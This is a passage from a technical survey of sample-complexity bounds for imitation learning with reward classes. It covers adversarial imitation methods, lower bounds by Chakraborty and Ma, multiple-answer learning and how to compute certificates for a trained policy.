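When the problem is linear with d features, on the order of d/ε² demonstrations are needed, a rate that an earlier method for that special case also achieved. For deterministic experts and finitely many states, other methods achieve the faster rate of 1/ε. Xu and colleagues leave open whether general reward classes allow this faster rate. Zhou and colleagues later studied fast rates through regularisation.

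On eight simulated control tasks, OPT-AIL matched or beat five other methods with one to ten expert trajectories and 500,000 interactions with the environment. With a single trajectory, it was the only method to come close to the expert on three of the tasks. The neural-network version uses a gradient penalty on the reward, so it misses sharp differences, as other methods with this penalty do.

### The variance of the expert's return

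Li and colleagues choose rewards in the same way, but their algorithm, MB-AIL, learns a model of the dynamics instead of Q-values. In each round it keeps every model that explains the episodes almost as well as the best one. It then selects the model and policy with the highest predicted return under the current reward. The guarantee is uniform over R. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations is

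σ_E² log(|R|/δ)/ε² + log(|R|/δ)/ε,

where σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return from one demonstration to the next, under whichever reward in R makes it largest. For infinite classes, a covering number replaces |R|.

Bernstein's inequality explains the form of this bound, because it uses the variance of the returns as well as their range, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. Bernstein's inequality limits the estimation error from m demonstrations to √(2σ_E²L/m) + L/(3m), where L = ln(2|R|/δ). For 1,000 rewards, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,100 demonstrations whatever the variance. Bernstein's requires about 2,300 if the standard deviation is 0.5, the maximum, but only about 120 if it is 0.05. The learner uses the same plain averages in both cases and does not need to know the variance.

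If the starting state is fixed and both the expert and the dynamics are deterministic, the variance is zero and the bound reduces to log(|R|/δ)/ε. This is still higher than necessary, because all demonstrations are identical and one gives the exact averages.

Li and colleagues also prove that any method needs on the order of σ_E²/ε² demonstrations in the worst case, even if it can run its own episodes. This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on ε and the variance but lacks the factor log|R|. For 1,000 rewards that factor is only 6.9, but for a reward network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each it can be above 200,000. They suspect the gap is hard to close, since the upper and lower bounds for log loss also differ by a factor of this kind, log|Π|.

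Their lower bound on the number of episodes shrinks as exp(−N), where N is the number of demonstrations, so it rules out little once there are a few dozen demonstrations, unless the class of possible dynamics is enormous. In the environment used for the proof, the expert's actions depend on the unknown dynamics, so demonstrations can replace exploration.

The experiments used 64 expert trajectories per task and three runs per method. OPT-AIL is the natural comparison because it has a similar bound on the number of demonstrations but does not use a model of the dynamics.

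| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | Ho and Ermon's method | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL also needed fewer interactions, for example 60,000 on Hopper compared with 210,000 for OPT-AIL. Every method used the same demonstrations, so the large difference in return on Humanoid probably comes from exploration and optimisation.

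### When each assumption needs fewer demonstrations

Li and colleagues compare their bound with the log-loss bound of Foster and colleagues in four cases. The table leaves out constants and confidence terms.

| Expert | Dynamics | Log loss, expert in Π | MB-AIL, reward in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² | σ_E² log\|R\|/ε² |
| Random | Deterministic | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² | σ_E² log\|R\|/ε² |
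| Deterministic | Random | log\|Π\|/ε | σ_E² log\|R\|/ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log\|Π\|/ε | log\|R\|/ε |

Li and colleagues write both variances as σ² in their comparison, but the two differ. For log loss, σ² measures only the effect of the expert's random choices, while σ_E² also includes randomness in the environment. A driver who always reacts in the same way has σ² = 0, but σ_E² is positive if random traffic makes the driver's return vary.

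The rates in ε therefore differ only in the third row. Suppose there are 1,000 rewards and e¹⁰⁰ policies, and σ_E² is 1/4. For a gap of 0.1, the reward-class bound is about 170 demonstrations and the log-loss bound is 1,000. For a gap of 0.01, they are about 17,000 and 10,000. The log-loss bound is smaller for gaps below σ_E² log|R|/log|Π|, which is about 0.017 here.

Li and colleagues call this a fundamental gap because copying only has to match the expert's actions, while adversarial imitation has to match how often the expert reaches each state. The gap is specific to these two methods, and replay estimation, a hybrid of them, avoids it in some problems by making an additional assumption about the expert's policy.

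Li and colleagues varied the size of the reward and policy networks on one task to test whether reward classes are smaller than policy classes. Halving the width of the reward network from 256 units lowered the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, and removing one of its two layers gave a return of 4,125. Reducing the policy network from 1,024 units to 256 lowered the return to 705. They take this as support for the claim that log|R| is usually smaller than log|Π|.

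The evidence is weak. The policy network was shrunk by a factor of four, but the reward network by at most a factor of two. Difficulty in training a policy network does not show that a class containing the expert must be large, and a good return under one true reward does not show that the small reward network can represent that reward. The experiments on small grids test the prediction more directly because they vary the reward class itself. They found that a smaller class can improve performance.

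### One known reward needs no demonstrations

If R contains only one reward function, log|R| is zero. The learner knows what to maximise, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, as Li and colleagues note. In a one-step problem, the learner can give the answer with the highest reward. The expert cannot do better, so the value gap is at most zero even with no demonstrations.

Copying the expert can be impossible in the same problem. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which each question has two possible answers and both are always correct. If there are 200 equally likely questions and the expert has a fixed answer to each, 100 demonstrations leave at least half of the questions unseen and give no information about the expert's answers to them. For some such expert, the expected total variation distance between the learner's answers and the expert's is therefore at least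 1/4, even though every policy earns the full return.

A learner needs no demonstrations, even for a family of a million rewards, if every question has an answer that is best under all of them. It needs demonstrations only where the rewards conflict, and log|R| limits how much the rewards in a family of size |R| can conflict.

### Why a small reward class assumes less about an optimal expert

When the expert is optimal for the true reward, a method that works for small reward classes also works for every small demonstrator class. Joshi and colleagues prove this by building a reward for each policy in the demonstrator class Π. The reward is 1 for any answer the policy gives with positive probability and 0 for any other answer. These rewards form a class with at most |Π| members.

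If the learner's value gap is at most ε under the reward built from the expert's policy, the learner gives one of the expert's possible answers with probability at least 1 − ε, because the expert earns 1 under that reward. All of those answers are optimal under the true reward, so the learner's gap under the true reward is also at most ε. This bound holds even if the true reward is not in the new class.

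The converse fails because a small reward class can require a large demonstrator class. With 1,000 questions and two correct answers to each, a single reward function describes the problem, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic optimal experts and infinitely many randomized ones. A demonstrator class that covers them all is too large for a useful log-loss guarantee.

The argument requires an optimal expert. If the expert gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, the constructed reward is 1 for those answers too, so a learner that always gives one of them would appear perfect. For a suboptimal expert, neither assumption implies the other in this way.

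### Two ways in which maximum likelihood fails

A learner that maximises likelihood needs a class of policies. Joshi and colleagues try two natural ways of deriving one from a reward class, and both can fail even when the reward class contains only two rewards and the expert is always correct.

The larger class contains every policy that gives only correct answers according to some reward in R. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the first reward only 0 is correct, and under the second both are. The first is the true reward, so the expert always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 to every demonstrated question and 1 to all others belongs to the class, because its answers are all correct under the second reward. It gives the demonstrated answers probability 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood. With 10,000 equally likely questions and 100 demonstrations, it is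 correct on at most 1% of questions.

The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood and makes no errors, so this failure depends on how the learner breaks a tie. The other construction avoids ties. It contains one policy for each reward, which chooses uniformly among the answers that are correct under that reward. Suppose there is one question, with 100 correct answers under reward A and 101 under reward B, and only one answer is correct under both. The true reward is B, and the expert always gives the shared answer. A's policy gives that answer with probability 1/100 and B's with probability 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects A's policy, which is correct 1% of the time however many demonstrations there are.

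In this second example, the expert does not choose uniformly, so it is outside the policy class and the log-loss guarantee does not apply. Maximum likelihood over the uniform policies still has a weaker guarantee. With enough demonstrations, for most questions, it gives a correct answer with probability at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest number of correct answers to any question. For essays, κ grows exponentially with length.

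A learner that hedges between the two rewards succeeds in both examples without any demonstrations, by giving the answer that is correct under both.

### Weighing the rewards instead of copying the expert

When no answer is correct under every reward that fits the demonstrations, the learner could choose the one that is correct under the most. Joshi and colleagues show that this majority rule can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|. Their own algorithm gives each reward a weight, initially 1, and processes the demonstrations one at a time. It answers each question before seeing the expert's answer, choosing the answer with the largest total weight of rewards under which it is correct. It then updates each weight:

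- If the expert's answer is wrong under the reward, the weight becomes 0.
- If the expert's answer is correct under the reward but the learner's is wrong, the weight doubles.
- If both are correct, the weight stays the same.

Suppose the questions are requests for a dinner recipe, and the true criterion is one of four: vegetarian, quick, cheap or nut-free. Thousands of recipes may meet each criterion. For the first request, no recipe meets all four, and the learner suggests one that is quick, cheap and nut-free but contains meat. The expert cares only whether a recipe is vegetarian, and suggests one that is vegetarian and quick but expensive and contains nuts.

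| Criterion | Learner's recipe | Expert's recipe | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Wrong | Correct | 2 |
| Quick | Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Cheap | Correct | Wrong | 0 |
| Nut-free | Correct | Wrong | 0 |

If the next request allows a vegetarian recipe or a quick one but not both, the learner chooses the vegetarian one. Under the majority rule, the two remaining criteria would be tied, and the learner might make another mistake. The learner never finds out whether its first recipe was wrong, and it doesn't need to learn which vegetarian recipes the expert prefers.

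The total weight fell from 4 to 3 in this example, and it can never rise. The rewards under which the learner's answer is correct have at least as much total weight as those under which the expert's is correct. Leaving aside the rewards under which both are correct, the weight that doubles is therefore at most the weight that drops to 0. If the expert is always correct, the true reward's weight never drops to 0, and it doubles with each of the learner's mistakes. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the initial total |R|, so M ≤ log₂|R|. For a million rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes on any sequence of questions. If the learner may give k answers and only the best one counts, a variant makes at most log|R|/log(k + 1) mistakes.

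### Imperfect experts and the number of demonstrations

If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, setting weights to 0 could eliminate the true reward. The general version of the algorithm therefore makes smaller changes. An answer's shortfall under a reward is the best possible reward for that question minus the reward the answer earns. After each demonstration, the algorithm multiplies each weight by

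(1 + γ)^(learner's shortfall) · (1 − γ)^(expert's shortfall),

where γ is a step size (not the discount factor). The total weight still cannot rise. If A and B are the learner's and the expert's total shortfalls under some reward after m demonstrations, then (1 + γ)^A·(1 − γ)^B ≤ |R|. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives, for γ up to 1/2,

A ≤ (1 + 2γ)B + log|R|/γ.

Let Δ be the expert's average shortfall, B/m. The learner's average shortfall exceeds Δ by at most 2γΔ + log|R|/(γm). Setting γ = √(log|R|/(2Δm)) makes these two terms equal, and their sum is √(8Δ log|R|/m). If the expert is nearly optimal, this γ is above 1/2, and using γ = 1/2 instead gives a bound of order log|R|/m.

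Because the learner answers each question before seeing the demonstration, every question is a fresh test of its current policy. A concentration inequality for sequences of this kind therefore turns the average over the demonstrations into a guarantee for new questions, even if the distribution of questions is unknown. To answer a new question, the final learner picks one of the m rounds at random and uses the weights from that round. Up to constants and a confidence term, its value gap is at most

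√(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m.

The number of possible answers does not appear in the bound. When the expert is always optimal, only the questions have to be independent, and the expert may choose each answer based on earlier ones.

With the theorem's constants, a million rewards and 95% confidence, the following numbers of demonstrations are enough:

| Limit on the expert's shortfall Δ | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 |
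|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 530,000 |
| 1 (any expert) | 470,000 | 46 million |

The constants are large. If the distribution of questions is known, combining the two-term inequality with Hoeffding's inequality gives about 3,500 and 350,000 demonstrations for any expert. These numbers follow a 1/√m rate, which Joshi and colleagues say an adaptation of Syed and Schapire's method would also achieve. The new bound improves on this result only for experts close to optimal and for small gaps.

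The faster rate also does not hold uniformly over R, because the guarantee covers only the rewards under which the expert's shortfall is at most Δ. Setting Δ = 1 covers every reward in R at once, but gives the slower rate. The expert in the recipe example is optimal if the criterion is vegetarian food but may be far from optimal if it is cost, so doing as well as the expert on all four criteria requires the slower rate.

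### What a finite reward class costs

The algorithm stores and updates one weight per reward, so its running time grows linearly with |R|, although the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically. A reward function with two adjustable 32-bit parameters has 2⁶⁴ possible settings, so the algorithm would need about 18 billion billion weights. The learner must also find the answer with the highest weighted reward among all possible answers, which is hard when the answers are written text. Joshi and colleagues suggest that simpler approximations might work in practice, but they do not test any.

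The logarithm can be large too. A network with p parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, so log₂|R| is at most 32p. For Ho and Ermon's HalfCheetah discriminator, which has 12,601 parameters, this bound is about 400,000. The theorem would then require 65 million demonstrations for a gap of 0.1, even with an optimal expert. For a reward model with a billion parameters, it would require about 5 trillion. Counting bits does not account for the many parameter settings that give almost the same function. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to measure continuous reward classes more precisely in this setting.

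The guarantee also depends on the reward class containing the true reward, or something close to it. If the person asking for recipes cares about taste, which none of the four criteria captures, the algorithm may suggest any vegetarian recipe, including one that nobody would eat. A learner that successfully copied the expert would avoid such recipes even without a reward for taste.

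## Lower bounds and the price of holding for all rewards at once, 2026

Every bound for a finite reward class since Syed and Schapire's has contained the logarithm of the number of rewards. Those bounds show that some method succeeds with that many demonstrations, but a better method might need fewer. In 2026 Chakraborty and Ma proved that no method can avoid the logarithm in general, even in one-step problems. They also compared how many demonstrations are needed for the uniform guarantee, which they call robust evaluation, and for standard evaluation, where one unknown reward is fixed before training.

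### What a lower bound for N rewards says

A lower bound of this kind means that for every N there is some class of N rewards on which every learner needs a certain number of demonstrations, even if it knows the class and has unlimited computing time. With fewer demonstrations, for every learner there is some distribution of contexts and some expert for which it fails with probability above δ.

Other classes of N rewards can be much easier. Suppose there is a single question with a million possible answers, and exactly one answer is correct under each of a million rewards. A learner that gives each answer as often as it occurs in the demonstrations is within 0.1 of the expert on all million rewards after about 740 demonstrations, with 95% confidence. This number comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in all cumulative frequencies at once, so it would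 be the same for a billion answers. The general bound for a million rewards, from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, is about 3,500 demonstrations.

### Two answers and a slight preference

The dependence on 1/ε² appears even with one question and two possible answers, one of them correct. The expert gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε. A learner that gives each answer half the time falls short of the expert by 2ε. To come within ε, it must give the correct answer with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so it has to find out which answer the expert gives more often.

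Among m demonstrations, the correct answer appears on average 2εm more times than m/2, while chance typically moves the count by about √m/2. The expert's preference can therefore be detected reliably only when m is at least of order 1/ε². With ε = 0.1, the expert is right 70% of the time, and about 15 demonstrations reduce the chance of picking the wrong answer to 5%. With ε = 0.01, the expert is right 52% of the time, and reaching the same 5% takes about 1,700 demonstrations.

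This expert is right only about half the time. Suppose instead that its accuracy is that low only on a fraction Δ of questions, the hard ones, and that it is always right on the rest. The learner can then fall short by ε/Δ on the hard questions and still be within ε overall. Reaching that accuracy takes on the order of (Δ/ε)² demonstrations of hard questions. Only a fraction Δ of all demonstrations contain a hard question, so the total needed is of order Δ/ε².

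### The lower bound for all rewards at once

For robust evaluation, let Δ be a limit on the expert's average shortfall from the best possible answers, under whichever reward in the class makes that shortfall largest. Theorem 2.6 of Chakraborty and Ma applies to every N of at least 2 and every δ below 1/16. It states that some class of N right-or-wrong rewards requires more than

Δ(log N + log(1/δ))/(262,144 ε²)

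demonstrations, rounded down, for every Δ above 0 and every ε up to Δ/256. The upper bound of Joshi and colleagues grows at the same rate in this range. For an arbitrary expert, Δ is 1, and the worst-case number is therefore of order (log N + log(1/δ))/ε².

The proof uses the two-answer example in many contexts at once:

1. Let d be log₂ N, rounded down. There are d hard contexts with two answers each, and the class contains all 2^d ways of choosing one correct answer per context. A few extra rewards bring the total to N without affecting the argument. The hard contexts share a probability of Δ, and an easy context, where the expert is always right, has the rest.
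2. In each hard context, the expert gives one answer with probability 1/2 + h and the other with probability 1/2 − h. A hidden list of d signs determines which answer it prefers.
3. The worst reward accepts, in every hard context, the answer that the learner gives less often than the expert. The value gap is therefore at least Δ times the average difference between the expert's and the learner's probabilities over those contexts.
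4. If the learner prefers the wrong answer in some context, the difference there is at least h. Each hard context appears in about mΔ/d demonstrations, which is too few to reveal the sign reliably if h is a small multiple of √(d/(mΔ)). Assouad's lemma, a standard tool for combining many such two-way decisions, shows that for some hidden list the learner gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong on average.
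5. For that list, the gap exceeds Δh/8 with probability at least 1/8. This threshold is of order √(Δ log N/m), so a gap of ε requires m to be of order Δ log N/ε².

A version with a single hard context supplies the log(1/δ) term.

The constant is far too small to be of practical use. With a million rewards, an arbitrary expert, 95% confidence and ε = 0.001, the theorem shows only that 64 demonstrations are not enough. A direct calculation on the same kind of class is more informative. It assumes 20 equally likely hard contexts, which give just over a million rewards, an expert that is nearly undecided in each context, and a learner that copies the recorded frequencies. By a normal approximation, this learner needs about 52,000 demonstrations for a gap of at most 0.01 on all rewards at once with 95% confidence, but only about 6,800 for any one reward fixed in advance.

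The two numbers differ because errors in different contexts can cancel under a fixed reward, while every error adds to the loss under the worst reward. Doubling the contexts to 40 raises the first number to about 91,000 and leaves the second unchanged.

### The lower bound for one fixed reward

Although the uniform guarantee is more than seven times as expensive in that example, Chakraborty and Ma show that standard evaluation has the same worst-case rate for large enough classes. They prove this with a different class. Here Δ limits the expert's shortfall only under the hidden reward. Theorem 2.3 covers every N of at least 2, every Δ from 0 to 1, and ε and δ up to 1/64. For some class of N rewards, the number of demonstrations must be at least a constant times

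(log N + log(1/δ))/ε + (Δ/ε²)·[log(1/δ) + log(1 + Nε²/(Δ + ε)²)].

The main part of the proof uses N rewards, one of which is the hidden reward that the learner has to identify. Each hard question has two possible answers and specifies which one each reward accepts, with all combinations equally likely. The expert gives the answer that the hidden reward accepts with probability 1/2 + h.

A learner can succeed without identifying the judge exactly, because a policy that follows the majority of a small group of judges agrees with each of them more often than chance. The proof shows that one policy can succeed for at most 1/h² judges, where h = 2ε/Δ. The demonstrations therefore only have to narrow the N judges down to a group of that size, which is why the last logarithm contains Nε² instead of N.

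The lower bound matches the upper bound, up to a constant, if N is at least (1 + Δ/ε)⁴. For an arbitrary expert and a gap of 0.01, this threshold is about 104 million rewards. The bounds also match if δ is at most 1/N, because log(1/δ) is then at least as large as log N. Outside these cases, standard evaluation might need fewer demonstrations than the upper bound. The robust lower bound needs neither condition.

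### Several responses

Suppose the learner gives k responses and only the best one counts, while the expert still gives one. Developers use this measure, called pass@k, for tasks such as programming, where tests can identify a correct program. In the two-answer example, a learner with two responses can give both answers and always be right, even without demonstrations.

When there are more possible answers than responses, the learner still needs demonstrations to discover which answers to include. A situation that occurs with probability ε appears after about 1/ε demonstrations, whereas detecting a preference of size ε takes about 1/ε².

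Chakraborty and Ma's algorithm weights the rewards as Joshi and colleagues' does, but it chooses k answers to each question, one at a time. For each choice, it considers only the rewards under which no earlier choice is correct, and picks the answer that is correct under the largest total weight of those rewards. After seeing the expert's answer, the algorithm multiplies a reward's weight by 1 + k/4 if only the expert was right under that reward, and by 3/4 if only the learner was. For rewards between 0 and 1, it applies the same rule to thresholds, such as whether the reward is at least 0.7.

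Again, the total weight cannot rise. Suppose the expert's answer is correct under rewards of total weight w that all k choices missed. The algorithm could have chosen that answer at every step, so each choice must have covered at least w of new weight outside the rewards that accept the expert's answer, and the k choices together cover at least kw. The update therefore removes at least kw/4 and adds kw/4.

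Under any one reward, the logarithm of the weight rises by log(1 + k/4) each time the learner does worse than the expert and drops by log(4/3) each time the learner does better. For k ≥ 2, the rise is at least as large as the drop, so the number of losses minus the number of wins is at most log N/log(1 + k/4). For a million rewards and two responses, this bound is about 34, regardless of the number of demonstrations or how poor the expert is. With one response, the rise would be only log 1.25, which is smaller than the drop, and the argument would fail.

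Dividing the net losses by m gives an average gap that falls as 1/m. For one fixed reward, Chakraborty and Ma prove that

(3 log N/log k + 3 log(1/δ) + 1)/ε

demonstrations are enough, rounded up. For the uniform guarantee, they replace δ with δ/N and apply a union bound, which adds 3 log N/ε. With a million rewards, 95% confidence and a gap of 0.01, the formulas give these numbers:

| Responses k | One fixed reward | All rewards at once |
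|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,000 | 11,100 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 6,000 |

Extra responses help much less in the last column because the added term does not depend on k. A better analysis could not remove this term for very small gaps, because Theorem 2.5 gives a class that requires on the order of (log N + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations under robust evaluation for every k.

The construction divides the contexts into blocks of k. Each context has 2k possible answers, so if no demonstration contains a context, the learner's k responses miss the expert's answer at least half the time on average. Each reward tests one context per block and accepts any answer in the others. Under a fixed reward, the learner risks a loss in a block only if the demonstrations missed that one context. The worst reward tests whichever context the demonstrations missed, so the learner has to see all k contexts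 in the block. This takes about log k times as many demonstrations as seeing one particular context, and this factor cancels the saving.

The theorem requires N to be at least 2k² and ε to be at most 1/384 of the smaller of Δ and 1/k. With ten responses, ε must be below 0.00026, so the theorem does not apply to the gap of 0.01 in the table. Chakraborty and Ma leave open the exact dependence on k at larger gaps and how much of the benefit remains when an imperfect checker chooses among the responses.

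### An expert that is optimal for every reward

If the expert is optimal under every reward in a finite class, almost every context has an answer that is best under all those rewards, so robust evaluation needs no demonstrations. The learner can find such an answer by choosing the one with the largest total reward across the class, because a shortfall under any reward would lower the total.

Standard evaluation with an optimal expert can still require on the order of (log N + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations, because the expert may be optimal only under the hidden reward, as in the recipe example. The uniform guarantee needs fewer demonstrations here because it relies on a much stronger assumption about the expert.

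### Multi-step problems with known dynamics

The lower bounds of Chakraborty and Ma hold even for a learner that knows the distribution of contexts, the one-step counterpart of known dynamics. Each proof fixes this distribution before choosing the hidden signs or the hidden judge, so knowing it gives the learner no information about them.

The lower bounds also apply to problems with many steps. Let the context be the starting state and the answer be the first action. The agent then moves to a state that records both and stays there, earning the same reward at every step. When returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the return equals the reward for the answer. Some classes of N rewards therefore require on the order of log N/ε² demonstrations whatever the horizon, even though the dynamics are known and deterministic. Chakraborty and Ma do not state this consequence, but it follows from their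 proof. Combining the two-term inequality with a union bound gives an upper bound of the same order, so this is the worst-case rate for arbitrary experts even with known dynamics.

The argument also adds the log N factor missing from Li and colleagues' lower bound. In the construction for all rewards, the variance of the expert's return is of order Δ, so the main term of their upper bound cannot be improved in general, except by constants and other logarithmic factors. The problem can be much easier under particular dynamics, as in the walking tasks where later steps reveal the right action.

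Known dynamics do help when the expert is nearly optimal for every reward. The learner can then compute the policy that minimizes the largest shortfall over the class. The expert's largest shortfall is at most Δ, so the learner's is too, and no value gap exceeds Δ. If Δ is at most ε, the learner needs no demonstrations. The learner cannot compute this policy without the distribution of contexts, which it needs to weigh a shortfall in one context against a gain in another.

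The results for several responses apply to fewer settings. Joshi and colleagues note that a problem with known, deterministic transitions reduces to a single step if the whole sequence of actions is treated as one answer. The reduction fails when transitions are random, because the agent has to react to events along the way.

### Infinite reward classes

For an infinite class, log N is infinite and the upper bounds give no guarantee. When experts are arbitrary and rewards are right-or-wrong, the proof of Theorem 2.6 suggests a replacement for log N. The proof only needs d contexts, each with two answers, on which the class contains every combination of correct answers. Any class with d such contexts, finite or infinite, therefore requires on the order of d/ε² demonstrations for the uniform guarantee.

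A standard upper bound on the estimation error is of order √(v/m), where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of context-answer pairs on which the rewards can produce every pattern of right and wrong. In the example with a million answers and one correct answer per reward, v is 1 because no reward accepts two answers, which is why the number of answers did not matter. The values of d and v can differ, so the bounds based on them do not always match.

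When the expert is always right, the rate for finite classes is log N/ε, but infinite classes require a different measure in place of log N. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that answers one question at a time. After each answer, the learner receives one correct answer but no indication of whether its own was correct.

Pour and colleagues describe the questions and revealed answers as a tree with a branch for every answer the learner might give. Along each branch, some reward in the class must accept all the revealed answers. Their mistake-unknown Littlestone dimension is the largest number d for which some tree forces at least d mistakes on every branch. They prove that the best deterministic learner makes at most this many mistakes, and that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer if there are enough rounds. For N rewards,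 the dimension is at most log₂ N.

The dimension can be small even for an infinite class. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for one unknown question in an infinite list and "no" for all others. A learner that says "no" until it sees a "yes" makes at most one mistake. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) defines another dimension of this type for learners that see only one correct answer per round.

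Independent demonstrations can be enough even when the dimension is infinite. Suppose any speed above an unknown limit counts as too fast. The dimension is infinite because an opponent who chooses the questions can keep asking about a speed halfway between the highest known to be acceptable and the lowest known to be too fast, and make the learner wrong every time. With independent questions and correct answers, about 370 demonstrations are enough to choose a limit that is wrong on at most 1% of new questions, with 95% confidence.

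*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) characterises which classes are learnable from independent, correct demonstrations when each question has at most ℓ correct answers. Here a hypothesis lists the correct answers to each question, so it serves as a right-or-wrong reward. A class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its hypotheses are learnable from examples that show all the correct answers.

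One example shows why intersections matter. One hypothesis accepts answers 2 and 3 to every question. Every other hypothesis accepts answer 1 to every question, plus either 2 or 3 depending on the question. The full set of correct answers to a single question therefore determines whether answer 1 is always right or always wrong. After seeing that set, the learner can answer every question correctly by always giving 1 if it is right and always giving 2 if it is wrong.

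If an expert never gives answer 1, its answers fit both kinds of hypothesis and so do not distinguish between them. The only safe answer to a new question is then the one in both sets. Whether that answer is 2 or 3 can vary arbitrarily from question to question, so no number of demonstrations reveals it for unseen questions.

Hanneke and colleagues show that when a class is learnable and the number of possible answers is finite, 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where ℓ is the number of correct answers per question. They also show that some classes require this rate. With three correct answers per question, halving ε can multiply the number of demonstrations by eight. The number needed for a finite class of size N cannot keep growing this fast as ε shrinks, because (log N)/ε demonstrations, with the confidence term, are always enough when the expert is always right.

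These results for infinite classes assume that every demonstrated answer is correct under one hidden hypothesis. Without that assumption, the choice of benchmark matters. Pour and colleagues give an example with one question, answers 1, 2 and 3, and three hypotheses that each accept a different pair. Each recorded answer is drawn uniformly at random. Suppose the learner gives answer 1 at least as often as either of the others. An opponent can make 1 the only correct answer when the recorded answer is 1, and make both 2 and 3 correct otherwise. The learner is then wrong at least 4/9 of the time, while the hypothesis that accepts 2 and 3 differs from the correct set only 1/3 of the time. More rounds do not reduce this difference of 1/9.

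The same class is easy under the value gap, because an expert that gives the three answers equally often earns 2/3 under each reward, and so does a learner that does the same. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how to extend Pour and colleagues' dimensions to several responses and imperfect experts.

The limit on the number of correct answers is also essential. Hanneke and colleagues prove that without it, no dimension that depends only on a class's finite subclasses is finite for every learnable class and infinite for all others. Written proofs and essays can have any number of correct versions, so a general theory for them would need a different kind of measure.

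## Computing a certificate for one trained policy

A developer with a trained policy and a fixed set of demonstrations can use the two-term inequality in reverse to compute a certificate. The certificate is an upper limit on the policy's R-distance that holds with the stated confidence.

### The procedure and its margins

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the developer wants 95% confidence.

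1. Write down the N test rewards before looking at the demonstrations.
2. For each test, average the return over the n demonstrations.
3. Freeze the policy, run it for M new episodes (rollouts) from the usual distribution of starting states, and average each test's return over them.
4. For each test, subtract the learner's average from the expert's, and take the largest difference.
5. Add one margin for the demonstrations and one for the rollouts.

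Each margin may fail with probability δ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the tests, the margins are

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) and √(ln(2N/δ)/(2M)).

Each covers an error in only one direction. The certificate can be too low only if the demonstrations understate the expert's return or the rollouts overstate the learner's.

With 1,000 tests, 500 demonstrations, 50,000 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the margins are 0.103 for the demonstrations and 0.010 for the rollouts. If the largest measured difference is 0.03, the certificate is 0.03 + 0.103 + 0.010 = 0.143.

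| Tests | Demonstrations | Demonstration margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.103 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.132 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 0.050 |

Rollouts are easy to collect in a simulator, but the certificate then describes the policy's behaviour in the simulator. On a physical robot, 5,000 episodes may be a more realistic number, which gives a rollout margin of 0.033.

Bounding the sum of the two errors, rather than each error separately, reduces the total margin from 0.113 to 0.100. For any one test, the sum exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2t²/(1/n + 1/M)), so there is no need to split δ between them.

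The margin is much smaller for some safety tests. Suppose an episode scores 1 if it has no collision and 0 otherwise. If no demonstration contains a collision, the expert's average is 1, the highest possible return, so it needs no margin. If none of the 50,000 rollouts contains a collision either, the certified gap on this test is 0.010, and an exact binomial calculation lowers it to 0.0002.

A better formula cannot remove the dependence on N in general. Suppose a certificate were always within ε of the true worst gap, for every policy at once. The expert's certificate would then be at most ε, so a learner could pick the policy with the lowest certificate and be within ε of the expert. Chakraborty and Ma's lower bounds for learners therefore also apply to such certificates.

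### Reusing demonstrations but not rollouts

The estimation error does not depend on the learner's policy, so the demonstration margin of 0.103 holds even for a policy trained on the same 500 demonstrations. Computing the certificate from only a held-out half of them would raise the margin to 0.146.

This argument requires the developer to fix the family of rewards before seeing the demonstrations. A reward written afterwards could be 0 at every recorded moment and 1 elsewhere, which would hide the failure of a learner that replays the recordings. A developer who wants to choose 1,000 tests after seeing the demonstrations can fix a pool of a million candidates beforehand and use the margin for the whole pool, 0.132.

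Rollouts from training are unsuitable because training selects for behaviour that scored well in them. Choosing among finished policies causes the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, the 2023 algorithms of Swamy and colleagues return the policy with the lowest validation error from all their rounds. Suppose 100 equally good policies are each evaluated on 500 rollouts, and returns have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest mean return will overstate that policy's true return by about 0.056 on average.

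Evaluating the chosen policy on new rollouts avoids this bias. A union bound over the 100 policies also works if each policy was frozen before its evaluation rollouts began. With 50,000 rollouts per policy, the union bound raises the rollout margin only from 0.010 to 0.012.

The rollouts must also come from the policy the developer will deploy. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in a mixture meets their guarantee under the true reward. Which policy does so can depend on the reward, so a certificate for the mixture does not cover an individual policy taken from it.

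### Low variance and dependent recordings

Hoeffding's inequality allows for returns that vary as much as possible. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give bounds that use the variance in the sample itself. If the recorded returns under a test have standard deviation s, the demonstration margin for that test is

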